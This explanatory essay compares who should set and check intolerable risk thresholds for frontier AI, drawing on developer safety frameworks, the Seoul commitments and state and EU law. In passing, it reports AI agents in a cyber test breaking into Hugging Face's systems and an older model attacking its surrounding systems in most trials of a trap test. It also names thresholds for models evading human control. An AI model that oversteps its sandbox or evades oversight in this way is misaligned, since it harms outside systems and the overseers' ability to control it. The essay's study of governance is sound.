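# Who should set and check intolerable risk thresholds for frontier AI

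## What setting and checking a threshold involves

An intolerable risk threshold is a limit, set in advance, beyond which the risk from an artificial intelligence (AI) model counts as unacceptable unless it is adequately reduced. These thresholds are meant for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models and systems at a given time, which companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build. They cover severe harms that a model might cause by helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a large cyberattack, or by evading human control. Several developers have published such limits for their own models, and some legislatures have begun to write related duties into law. There is still disagreement about who should set the limits and who should check whether a model has crossed one.

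### Four kinds of threshold

Limits for AI models are expressed in different units, and the terms for them are used loosely. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) define the main terms for the experts they surveyed, but warn that neither "capability threshold" nor "red line" has a universally accepted meaning.

A risk threshold is a limit expressed as a probability and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives a template in which the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a certain amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. Nobody has agreed on the numbers for AI, but a US aviation rule of the same form limits the probability of failures that would prevent a safe landing to one in a billion per flight-hour.

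A capability threshold is a limit defined by what a model can do, usually paired with the safeguards the developer must have in place once a model reaches it. Anthropic's safety framework (its published policy on thresholds, tests and responses) includes one for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches it if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use such weapons with catastrophic potential (quoted in Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*). The developer may still release a model that reaches a capability threshold if the safeguards are strong enough.

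A red line marks a capability or behaviour that is unacceptable whatever safeguards surround it. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that can replicate itself. They would put the working threshold several levels before that point, so that a developer has to act while there is still a margin of safety.

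A training-compute threshold is a limit on the number of calculations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft or tampering. A US executive order set a similar threshold at 10²⁶ operations, but the government rescinded the order in January 2025.

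These units differ in how directly they relate to harm. Risk estimates address it directly, but for AI they are still highly unreliable. Capabilities are easier to test, but they only partly determine risk, because harm also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society has prepared. Training compute is the easiest to measure, and developers can forecast it before training begins, but it is only a rough guide to capability. Koessler and colleagues therefore treat it as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look, and consider it unsuitable for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. So an intolerable risk threshold will normally be a risk threshold, a capability threshold or a red line.

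Most developers have based their thresholds on capabilities. Anterola and colleagues cite a count by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, which found capability thresholds in nine of twelve published safety policies. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of developers, describes one hybrid, outcome-based thresholds, which Meta has adopted. The developer first lists the outcomes it regards as intolerable and the scenarios that could lead to them, then assesses whether its model would uniquely enable one of those scenarios.

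### The two Seoul documents

The dispute over who sets the limits took its current form at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, which South Korea and the United Kingdom co-chaired. The summit produced two documents on successive days, one from companies and one from governments.

On 21 May the two host governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a voluntary text that the policy archive AGORA reproduces. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, and also Mistral AI of France, Samsung Electronics and Naver of South Korea, and Zhipu.ai of China. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. Each also promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", wording that leaves open who decides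 whether a risk is intolerable.

The rest of the text gives that job mainly to the company, which sets the thresholds, checks whether a model has breached them and monitors how close a model has come. The company should take input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", and should explain how it reached its decisions. Its risk assessments should consider results from outside testers, again as appropriate. It promises not to develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the risk below the threshold. It also promises to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in judging the risks, the adequacy of its framework and its adherence to that framework.

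A day later, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union adopted the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). China took part in the ministerial meetings but did not join the agreement, as MLex reported in *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). In the statement, the ministers acknowledge their role in identifying thresholds, "in partnership with the private sector, civil society, academia and the international community". They single out models that could meaningfully assist non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons and models that could evade human oversight. They also recognise that governments have an increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations, and reaffirm that developers bear a particular responsibility for the safety of their systems.

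Each document gives its own signatories the main role and everyone else an advisory or supporting one. The companies would consult governments, and the governments would work with companies, academics and civil society groups. Neither text covers what happens if a company and its home government disagree about where the limit lies. The companies wrote of risks that are intolerable, while the ministers wrote of risks that would be "severe" without mitigation. One can call a risk severe without having decided to refuse to accept it.

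The ministers hoped to have proposals ready before the summit in France, which took place in February 2025. At a session there, the British AI Security Institute and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, brought together developers, regulators and people from the nuclear and aviation industries. The OECD's account of the session, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, still lists what to do when a model crosses a threshold as an open question. Meanwhile, the companies had begun to publish their frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares the first set and finds that they cover similar risks but differ in their tiers and in how they manage those risks.

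### The candidates

Developers, the companies that train the models, currently write most of the thresholds and run many of the tests. Legislatures could set a limit in law. Regulators, the public authorities that apply such laws, could set the limit in detailed rules or decide case by case whether a developer has respected it. AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI and study its risks. Their names vary, and the British one is now called the AI Security Institute. Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization, publish technical standards that companies and regulators in many countries can adopt. International bodies could recommend limits, or states could negotiate them by treaty. Schuett and colleagues asked their experts about another option, a panel of stakeholders drawn from several of these groups.

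A third-party evaluator, a body outside both the developer and the state that tests models or reviews a developer's practices, could also do the checking. A public authority might accredit such a body, formally recognizing it as competent and independent. When a developer decides whether its own model has crossed a threshold, this is called self-assessment.

### Five tasks in one case

Setting and checking a threshold involves five tasks: choosing how much risk is tolerable, turning that choice into something measurable, testing the model, judging the result, and enforcing the consequence. No single organisation has to do them all. Established risk management already separates some of these tasks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a process in which an organisation first sets its criteria for acceptable risk, then gathers evidence on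 likelihood and consequences, and finally compares the evidence with the criteria.

**Choosing the tolerable level.** Koessler and colleagues imagine a company whose deployment of a system adds 0.01% to the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. Whether that is too much depends on how one weighs possible deaths against the system's benefits, how much the cost of further precautions should count, and what to do when all of these quantities are uncertain. The company's board, a legislature, a regulator or a group of states could decide. According to Anterola and colleagues, laws in California and New York already require developers to mitigate catastrophic risks, which both states define as risks of contributing materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. That definition specifies how severe the harm must be,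 but someone still has to choose what probability of it is tolerable.

**Making it measurable.** No laboratory test reads off a 0.01% change in the chance of an attack, so somebody has to work out what such a change would look like in a model. Koessler and colleagues propose building a risk model, a map of the routes from a capability to a harm, and using it to find the level of capability at which the estimated risk would pass the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold. Anterola and colleagues put numbers into the map with a simple product:

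$$E[H] = N \times P \times h$$

Expected harm per year, $E[H]$, is the number of attempts, $N$, times the probability that an attempt succeeds, $P$, times the harm from each success, $h$. The harm that AI adds is the difference between this figure with AI and without it. The method then multiplies that difference by a factor for how the developer releases the model: 1 for ordinary public access, less for access limited to vetted users, and possibly more for publishing the model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone can then copy and modify. When the method was applied to biological weapons, the evidence was judged too thin to support a number.

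Developers have defined their thresholds in words rather than numbers. OpenAI's threshold is whether a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's is whether a model helps "low to medium resourced actors" in a way that leads to additional expected harm on a severe scale. A standards body could replace these with one shared wording and one measurement procedure, and a safety institute or a university could supply the underlying risk model.

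**Testing the model.** The cheapest test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. Raman and colleagues suggest using benchmarks as a first screen and following a worrying score with red teaming, in which specialists probe the model at length. An uplift study compares how well people perform a task with and without the model. All three have a gap in biology. Anterola and colleagues point out that most existing tests cover the steps where an attacker needs information. There are no agreed tests for what AI contributes to the later physical steps. The developer could run the tests itself or give a safety institute or third-party evaluator access to the model.

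**Judging the result.** Test scores rarely settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. Suppose an uplift study finds that the average benefit to novices is below the threshold, but the margin of error reaches above it. Raman and colleagues note that a developer might compare either the average or the upper end of the range with the threshold. The same data would clear the model under the first rule and leave it in doubt under the second. OpenAI said that it lacked "definitive evidence" that its GPT-5 model had reached the company's threshold for biological and chemical risk, and treated the model as if it had. Anthropic, in its April 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.7, wrote that it is hard to be confident whether a model crosses even the lower of its two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. Both companies were assessing their own models, and a regulator or an accredited evaluator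 might have judged the same evidence differently.

**Enforcing the consequence.** If the model has crossed the threshold, someone must ensure that the developer adds safeguards, restricts access or withholds the model. Under the Seoul commitments, the developer enforces this itself. A regulator with the necessary powers could order these measures, and a court could impose a penalty. Anterola and colleagues observe that California's statute penalises a developer for failing to follow its own framework, but that no existing instrument enforces a minimum threshold common to all companies.

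Two releases in April 2026 show what can happen when different parties are responsible for different tasks. In one cybersecurity test, a model has to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts. OpenAI classified the model as having reached its "High" cyber threshold, added safeguards and set up a restricted-access programme. In the same month, the British AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which completed the attack in six of ten attempts. Anterola and colleagues judge that this model also reached the threshold as OpenAI defines it. But Anthropic's framework had no cyber threshold, so the institute's result triggered no action under it.

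## The case for developers setting their own thresholds

Each developer chooses which dangers its framework covers, which is why Anthropic's had no cyber threshold in April 2026. The version it adopted in July still has none. In 2025, OpenAI moved persuasion and political manipulation out of its framework because they did not fit its definition of severe harm. The case for leaving such choices to the companies is largely practical, and the Frontier Model Forum has set out most of it.

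The argument starts from the difficulty of measuring risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) contrasts AI with aviation, where regulators have long records of failures and understand how aircraft fail. AI has no such history, it may fail in new ways, and the damage depends on how people and institutions respond. The Forum therefore favours capability thresholds as a compromise for now.

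A capability threshold is useful only if someone can find out what the model can do, and the developer is better placed to do this than an outsider. OpenAI's testers run a model at its highest settings, with the best supporting software available, in a version that almost never refuses a request on safety grounds, because a determined attacker might get round the refusals. An outsider can run the same test only if the company provides that version. The developer can also test a model during training, when outsiders may not know that it exists. If the model turns out to be dangerous, someone must judge whether its safeguards are strong enough, and the developer has the advantage of having built them.

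Companies can also correct a bad limit quickly. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The first version required stronger safeguards if a model showed an early ability to copy itself and acquire resources. In October 2024 Anthropic concluded that this ability, at the level it had specified, did not justify those safeguards, and made it a checkpoint for further testing instead. It also dropped a requirement for a sixfold buffer between a model and the next threshold, because the science of testing was not precise enough to support that figure. If a legislature had written either rule into a statute, the error would probably have lasted longer.

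The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) also argues for tying each precaution to a capability, because most of the dangers have not yet materialised. A developer that built every safeguard now would waste effort on some of them, while one that waited for proof of harm would act too late.

The Forum writes that deciding how much risk is acceptable requires public discussion and "appropriate governance structures to represent collective values and priorities". It does not claim that developers should have the last word. The industry therefore has a strong case for developers turning a limit into something measurable and testing for it, but its case for developers choosing the tolerable level amounts to an argument that they should do so until someone else is ready to.

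### How the companies write their limits

Once a model reaches a capability threshold, the developer must decide whether it may release the model, or train it further, with safeguards in place. The Forum calls the standard for this decision an acceptable deployment threshold. Companies define the capabilities in some detail, but they describe this standard with phrases such as "sufficiently minimize" (OpenAI) and "appropriately mitigate" (Amazon), which leave much more to judgement.

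One of the four capability thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers AI that automates research and development. Anthropic worries that a sudden acceleration in AI research could bring on all the other dangers very quickly. It will treat the threshold as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if AI progress reaches twice its earlier pace and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Twice the pace means two years of progress in one. For example, if developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, the effective gain is 3 × 3 = 9 times per year. At the doubled pace, it would be 9 × 9 = 81 times.

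Anthropic's own experts draft the risk assessment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment should go ahead. They report the decision afterwards to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to help keep it to its public mission. If a model reaches the research threshold, Anthropic plans to log and analyse all critical development work, examine its models systematically for dangerous tendencies, and publish its findings with at least one outside review. It recommends that every developer at this stage make a strong argument that even state-backed users and malicious employees could not use the models to cause a catastrophe, but it does not guarantee that it will do so itself.

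OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for each danger it tracks. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. At the High level, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases the model. At the Critical level, it must halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. A committee of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, appoints the group's members and may act without the group's participation. The board can reverse the decision.

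Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Its weapons threshold, quoted earlier, concerns help to actors with low to medium resources. The Frontier Model Forum treats reaching such a level as a sign that the model may need a closer risk assessment and stronger protection. Version 2.0 of Google's framework was current when the Forum compared the companies in June 2025. In that version, Google warned that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

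### The author also pays

The main objection to this arrangement is that strict limits hurt the developer that sets them, because they delay its products and take computing power away from its research while competitors carry on. Even a well-intentioned company could then settle one doubtful point after another in favor of continuing work.

Definitions of harm somewhat support the worry. OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. The California and New York laws described earlier start at more than 50 people or a billion dollars. An attack that killed 500 people would therefore meet the legal definition but not OpenAI's. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety measures deal with lesser harms. That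 is reasonable, but the high bar also means that fewer dangers can stop a release.

A more direct test came on 6 August 2026, when OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The company published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the next day. It paused all work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements. OpenAI was already dealing with a separate failure. During a cyber test, agents running a different unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI had then stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks.

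On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold. It estimated that the company's new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. The large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) formally designated Astra as the company's first Critical model and announced that the safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI released the model broadly two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

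Part of this record favours the developers. OpenAI found the capability itself, told the public within a day and accepted weeks of delay. An outside authority would first have had to learn that the model existed. The threshold, most of which dated from 2023, made the company slow down, as intended.

The rest of the record supports the objection. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted on an online forum in 2025, had pointed out that the company had not yet specified its responses to Critical thresholds. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached one. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was still in progress on 18 August, and the September announcement applied the 2025 definition of Critical. So OpenAI worked out what a Critical model required while it had one waiting for release.

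OpenAI gave substantial evidence for Astra's safeguards. In tests of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a trap from the hardest tasks in the test that had led to the Hugging Face break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of trials, while Astra never did. But the announcement did not include the scores Astra had to reach, so readers cannot tell whether a refusal rate of, for example, 80% would have stopped the release.

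### Anthropic's change of February 2026

While OpenAI completed a limit it had left unfinished, Anthropic withdrew one it had already written. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. This commitment did not depend on what other companies did. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 of the policy, published on 24 February 2026, removed the unilateral commitment.

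Anthropic's reason, which it repeats in the current version, is that the total risk depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace. The paused company would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world might end up less safe. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen", but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

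In the new policy, Anthropic separates the measures it plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from those it thinks the whole industry should take. It promises to promote the industry-wide measures but does not commit to following them alone. It also publishes safety goals and grades its progress on them, but calls the goals "not hard commitments". In exchange, Anthropic is to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks and admitting when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms.

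Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that have crossed the research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until its own protections match theirs. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies. In April it added that it remains free to pause at other times, which leaves the decision to the company.

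A critic can reply that Anthropic gave up the promise before the problem it feared had occurred. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) reported in its log of policy changes that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Crossing that threshold would have obliged the company to make a reasoned case that it had dealt with the risk of its models pursuing goals of their own. Two weeks after that report, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The dates do not prove that it did so to avoid the burden of complying, and the argument about competitors could be sound either way. But the timing fits the objection's prediction that a company will loosen a limit as its models get close to it.

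Anthropic also revised its definition of the research threshold in April and again in July. Under the July wording, a model does not cross the threshold if the overall pace of progress is steady or slowing, even if AI tools have made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. Anthropic says it wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace gives no sign of that. The clarification may well be right, but a regulator worried about how quickly society can adapt might have drawn the line elsewhere.

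Anthropic's argument about competitors also weakens the case for leaving limits to developers. If no company can keep an absolute limit while its rivals ignore it, companies will abandon the limits they set separately when those limits matter most. Anthropic itself writes that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably "governance of all relevant frontier AI developers by third parties", who would decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough.

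### Clauses about competitors

OpenAI has kept its duties at each threshold but allows itself to weaken them in response to a rival. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of danger. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly, remain more protective than the rival, and share information to show that it is.

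Other companies consider competitors' models as part of the assessment itself. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Microsoft considers how much a model adds to what people can already do with available tools, including models whose weights anyone can download. Meta asks whether a model enables an outcome that existing tools, including other frontier models, do not. Google's 2025 framework allowed lower security for a model if it was no more capable than widely available models that had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks.

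A sensible argument for such clauses is that if a would-be attacker can already use an unprotected model, strict safeguards on an equally capable one prevent little harm and inconvenience everyone else. The Forum adds that a baseline fixed in, say, 2023 could hold back careful companies while careless ones proceed, and would not reflect changes in the world unrelated to AI.

The Forum also warns of "risk creep". Suppose each new model may add no more than one percentage point to the yearly chance of some catastrophe, compared with the models already on the market. Ten releases that each add 0.9 points would all pass, and together they would add nine points. If the limit were measured against a fixed baseline, the second release would exceed it. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than its rival slows this increase in risk, but the least careful developer still determines how much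 risk the others may accept.

The argument for these clauses is strongest for deliberate misuse, where an attacker can switch from one model to another, and much weaker for accidents. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own test, lax security at a competitor would not have made the harm any smaller. When OpenAI announced the safeguards for Astra, it argued that they were sufficient in themselves and did not rely on its competitor clause.

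### What holds a company to its own limits

Defenders of self-set thresholds can point to several checks on a company tempted to go easy on itself, of which publication is the most useful. When Anthropic judged that its Claude Mythos 5.1 model fell short of the threshold for helping to develop novel chemical or biological weapons, it admitted to "some uncertainty". MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, examined the published evidence and found that most of the judgement depended on exercises in which people probed the models and the models failed to show strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance. Without publication, nobody outside the company could have identified the basis for the decision. But outsiders see only what the company chooses to release, and they cannot make it change its decision.

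OpenAI's board can overturn a release. At Anthropic, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a Risk Report if the decision to proceed depends heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks. This rule is valuable because it requires wider agreement when the temptation to proceed is greatest. A board can restrain an executive who is in a hurry, but it is less well placed to correct a bias that the whole company shares, because its members are responsible for the same business. Anthropic's board also approves changes to the policy, after consulting the Trust, so it can relax the rules it oversees.

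Employees provide another internal check. Anthropic promises to show its unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 of them, accept anonymous reports of violations and protect those who make them. OpenAI also has a procedure for raising concerns. These arrangements depend on a company keeping people with the expertise and standing to object, which outsiders may find hard to verify. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists.

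Reputation gives companies a reason to keep promises that the public can easily check. Anthropic relies on this when it publishes safety goals and promises to try not to weaken a goal merely because the company has missed it. The pressure works well on a promise with a deadline, such as publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, but less well on a promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, because the company can nearly always argue that it has done so. It also did not prevent the February change, which Anthropic made openly and explained at length.

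Some state laws and the EU's AI Act now require frameworks, and California can penalise a developer that does not follow its own. This gives companies more to lose by breaking a clear promise. But a company can also reduce its legal risk by promising less or using vaguer words, as long as the law lets it decide what to promise. There is no evidence that this incentive drove the February change, which Anthropic attributes to competition in its policy.

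## The case for legislatures and regulators

Supporters of public limits want a legislature or regulator, rather than the developer, to decide how much risk is tolerable, mainly because of who bears that risk.

If someone uses an AI model to start an epidemic or shut down a power grid, most of the victims will have had no say in the model's release, and many will never have used it. Economists call this kind of harm to others an externality. Whoever decides how much of this risk is acceptable decides on behalf of all those people. Proponents argue that in a democracy, such decisions should be made by bodies the public can hold to account, either an elected legislature or a regulator acting under powers the legislature has given it.

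Where a single accident could kill many people, companies usually operate within limits that a public body has set, even though they expose strangers to other risks all the time without asking a legislature first. The argument gives the public a claim to choose the tolerable level of risk, but it does not follow that a legislature should design or run the tests.

Koessler and colleagues accept the argument but would not act on all of it yet. They write that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies, particularly where an activity creates externalities. But a company that releases a model accepts some level of risk, even if it has not written that level down. Koessler and colleagues therefore want companies to define risk thresholds now, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding what to train or release.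 As risk estimates improve, risk thresholds set by regulators should inform those decisions directly. They expect agreement on an acceptable level of risk to be hard to reach, so they want the discussion to start early.

If a regulator decided how much risk is too much, the company would still work out which capabilities cross that line and which safeguards bring the risk back under it. This avoids writing today's safeguards into law and rewards a company that finds cheaper or better ones, but it also gives the company a reason to underestimate the risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting the estimate of a biological attack into stages, from the initial idea to the release of the agent, and giving each stage to a different assessor. This would make it harder for any one assessor to steer the total. The regulator might still have to make its own estimates, which takes expertise and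 money.

Raman and colleagues propose a similar division of labour but put more weight on differences between societies. Infrastructure damage that a rich country could recover from might be catastrophic in a poorer one. A model that works badly for some groups may cause deeper resentment in a country with a history of mistreating them. They conclude that companies cannot set risk tolerances alone, and cite a survey of experts in support. They also want the limits to cover large-scale discrimination, misinformation and economic disruption, as well as weapons and cyberattacks.

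Raman and colleagues propose that the state set the tolerances and the developer show that its model stays within them. The developer would do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Regulators would no longer have to wait for a failure and then prove that the company was at fault. Raman and colleagues think this could encourage companies to release models in phases. They concede that a safety case is hard to write for a general-purpose model, because the model's capabilities interact and new ones appear in use. The state would also need people who can evaluate safety cases.

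### Nuclear power and aviation

Other dangerous industries already divide the work this way. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a study by Behrens and Özcan for the think tank International Center for Future Generations, compares AI with nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines. In all four, government agencies commonly define what counts as safe enough, and companies have to prove that they comply. Nuclear operators, airlines and drug makers need a licence, which the agency can refuse, and inspectors keep returning after the agency grants it. Every company of the same type in a country faces the same rules.

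The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires operators to show that the chance of damage to a reactor's core is below one in 10,000 per year of operation. For a large release of radioactivity, the limit is one in a million. France is ten times stricter on core damage, at one in 100,000. In aviation, manufacturers must submit technical assessments and scientific studies to show the US regulator that they meet its one-in-a-billion limit.

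A public limit need not be a single number. The British nuclear regulator judges each plant separately and relies less on figures. It expects the operator to keep reducing the risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. Koessler and colleagues report that it still treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Australia's aviation regulator also relies on individual safety cases, which Behrens and Özcan say has let it accommodate new technologies such as drones quickly.

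Some regulators have built a particular dislike of large disasters into their limits. The Dutch rule for nuclear accidents, which Koessler and colleagues cite, sets the highest acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills $10 \times N$ people at

$$P_{\max} = \frac{10^{-5}}{N^2}$$

For ten deaths, $N$ is 1 and the limit is one in 100,000. For 100 deaths, $N$ is 10 and the limit is one in ten million. The larger accident is ten times as deadly, but the regulator requires it to be a hundred times less likely. In effect, the Dutch have decided that one accident with 100 deaths is worse than ten accidents with ten deaths each. Engineers can calculate the consequences of such a choice, but they have no special authority to make it for everyone else.

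Regulators' record also has weaknesses. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, authorities accept a yearly probability of between one in a million and one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Most regulators seem to have copied a figure from elsewhere, and Koessler and colleagues found few that had systematically weighed costs against benefits. Public limits can therefore be much less deliberate than the legitimacy argument suggests. They also tend to come late. The United States adopted safety guidelines for federal dams in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam failed.

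Behrens and Özcan acknowledge that no other industry resembles advanced AI in all its main features. Most importantly here, AI lacks a long failure record, as the Frontier Model Forum also stressed. A limit of one in 10,000 does little good if nobody can estimate the probability to within a factor of 100. The comparison is therefore good support for setting a public limit and making the company prove compliance, but weaker support for stating the limit as a precise number today. The British approach may be the more useful model for now.

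### What current law decides

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois define a catastrophe but do not say how likely one may be.

Under California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute materially to the harms described earlier, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over a billion dollars in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident, and the model must have done one of three things:

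- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that is already publicly available in much the same form, and lawful activity by the federal government. It lists the dangers a developer should consider, but its only guidance on probability is the phrase "foreseeable and material", which leaves it unclear whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of 51 deaths would qualify.

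The act then leaves developers to set the thresholds themselves. Its strictest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which must publish a framework describing how they approach "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. They must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, about 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest of these companies. The act does not let the state reject a threshold for being too lax, so a developer could set a very high limit and still comply fully if it described the limit honestly and kept to it.

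The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed amendments that went slightly further than the final act. They would have required developers to disclose when a model exceeded their capability thresholds and what they had done about it. The act instead requires summaries of the developer's risk assessments and their results.

California deliberately chose a light touch. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lawmakers who act too early may entrench rules that do not work, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. California therefore let the companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own risk management, and required them to publish evidence that could support better laws later. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also calls mandatory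 transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. This is a reasonable defence of a first law, but it leaves open how much evidence would justify a second.

New York and Illinois have largely followed California. New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 to adopt California's wording on which models are covered, according to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Illinois's governor signed its law on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that it closely tracks the definitions, thresholds and structure of the other two. The Senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same definition of catastrophic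 risk and the same clause leaving capability thresholds to the developer. It delays the duty to publish a framework until 2028 and raises the maximum penalty for repeated violations to $3 million. Illinois also requires an outside audit, but in the Senate's version the auditor checks compliance with the law, which sets no limit on risk.

The European Union's AI Act uses a wider idea of harm, "systemic risk", which covers more than single disasters. Raman and colleagues point out that under the Act, this risk grows with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. Providers' measures against these risks must be proportionate to the risks' severity and probability. Koessler and colleagues suggest that risk thresholds could be one way to meet that requirement, but the provision they quote does not contain a threshold.

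A Code of Practice details these duties. Its second draft, from December 2024, called for a statement of the conditions under which development and release would stop because safeguards could not keep risk "below an unacceptable level", but the passage did not define that level. European lawmakers have been more willing to restrict uses, and the Act prohibits certain AI practices outright. Raman and colleagues propose that regulators also prohibit sensitive uses of frontier models, such as in healthcare or lending, where the risk is too uncertain to estimate.

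### Knowledge, influence and reach

A sound estimate of expected harm needs information from both companies and governments. Companies know far more about their models than any legislature does, and much of the testing depends on access that only they can give, as the previous section showed. In the formula given earlier, a developer can judge well how much its model raises an attacker's chance of success. It knows much less about how many people are planning attacks, or how well hospitals and power companies would cope. Koessler and colleagues note that governments hold intelligence on both. The companies' expertise is therefore a poor reason to let them decide alone, though it is a reason to consult them.

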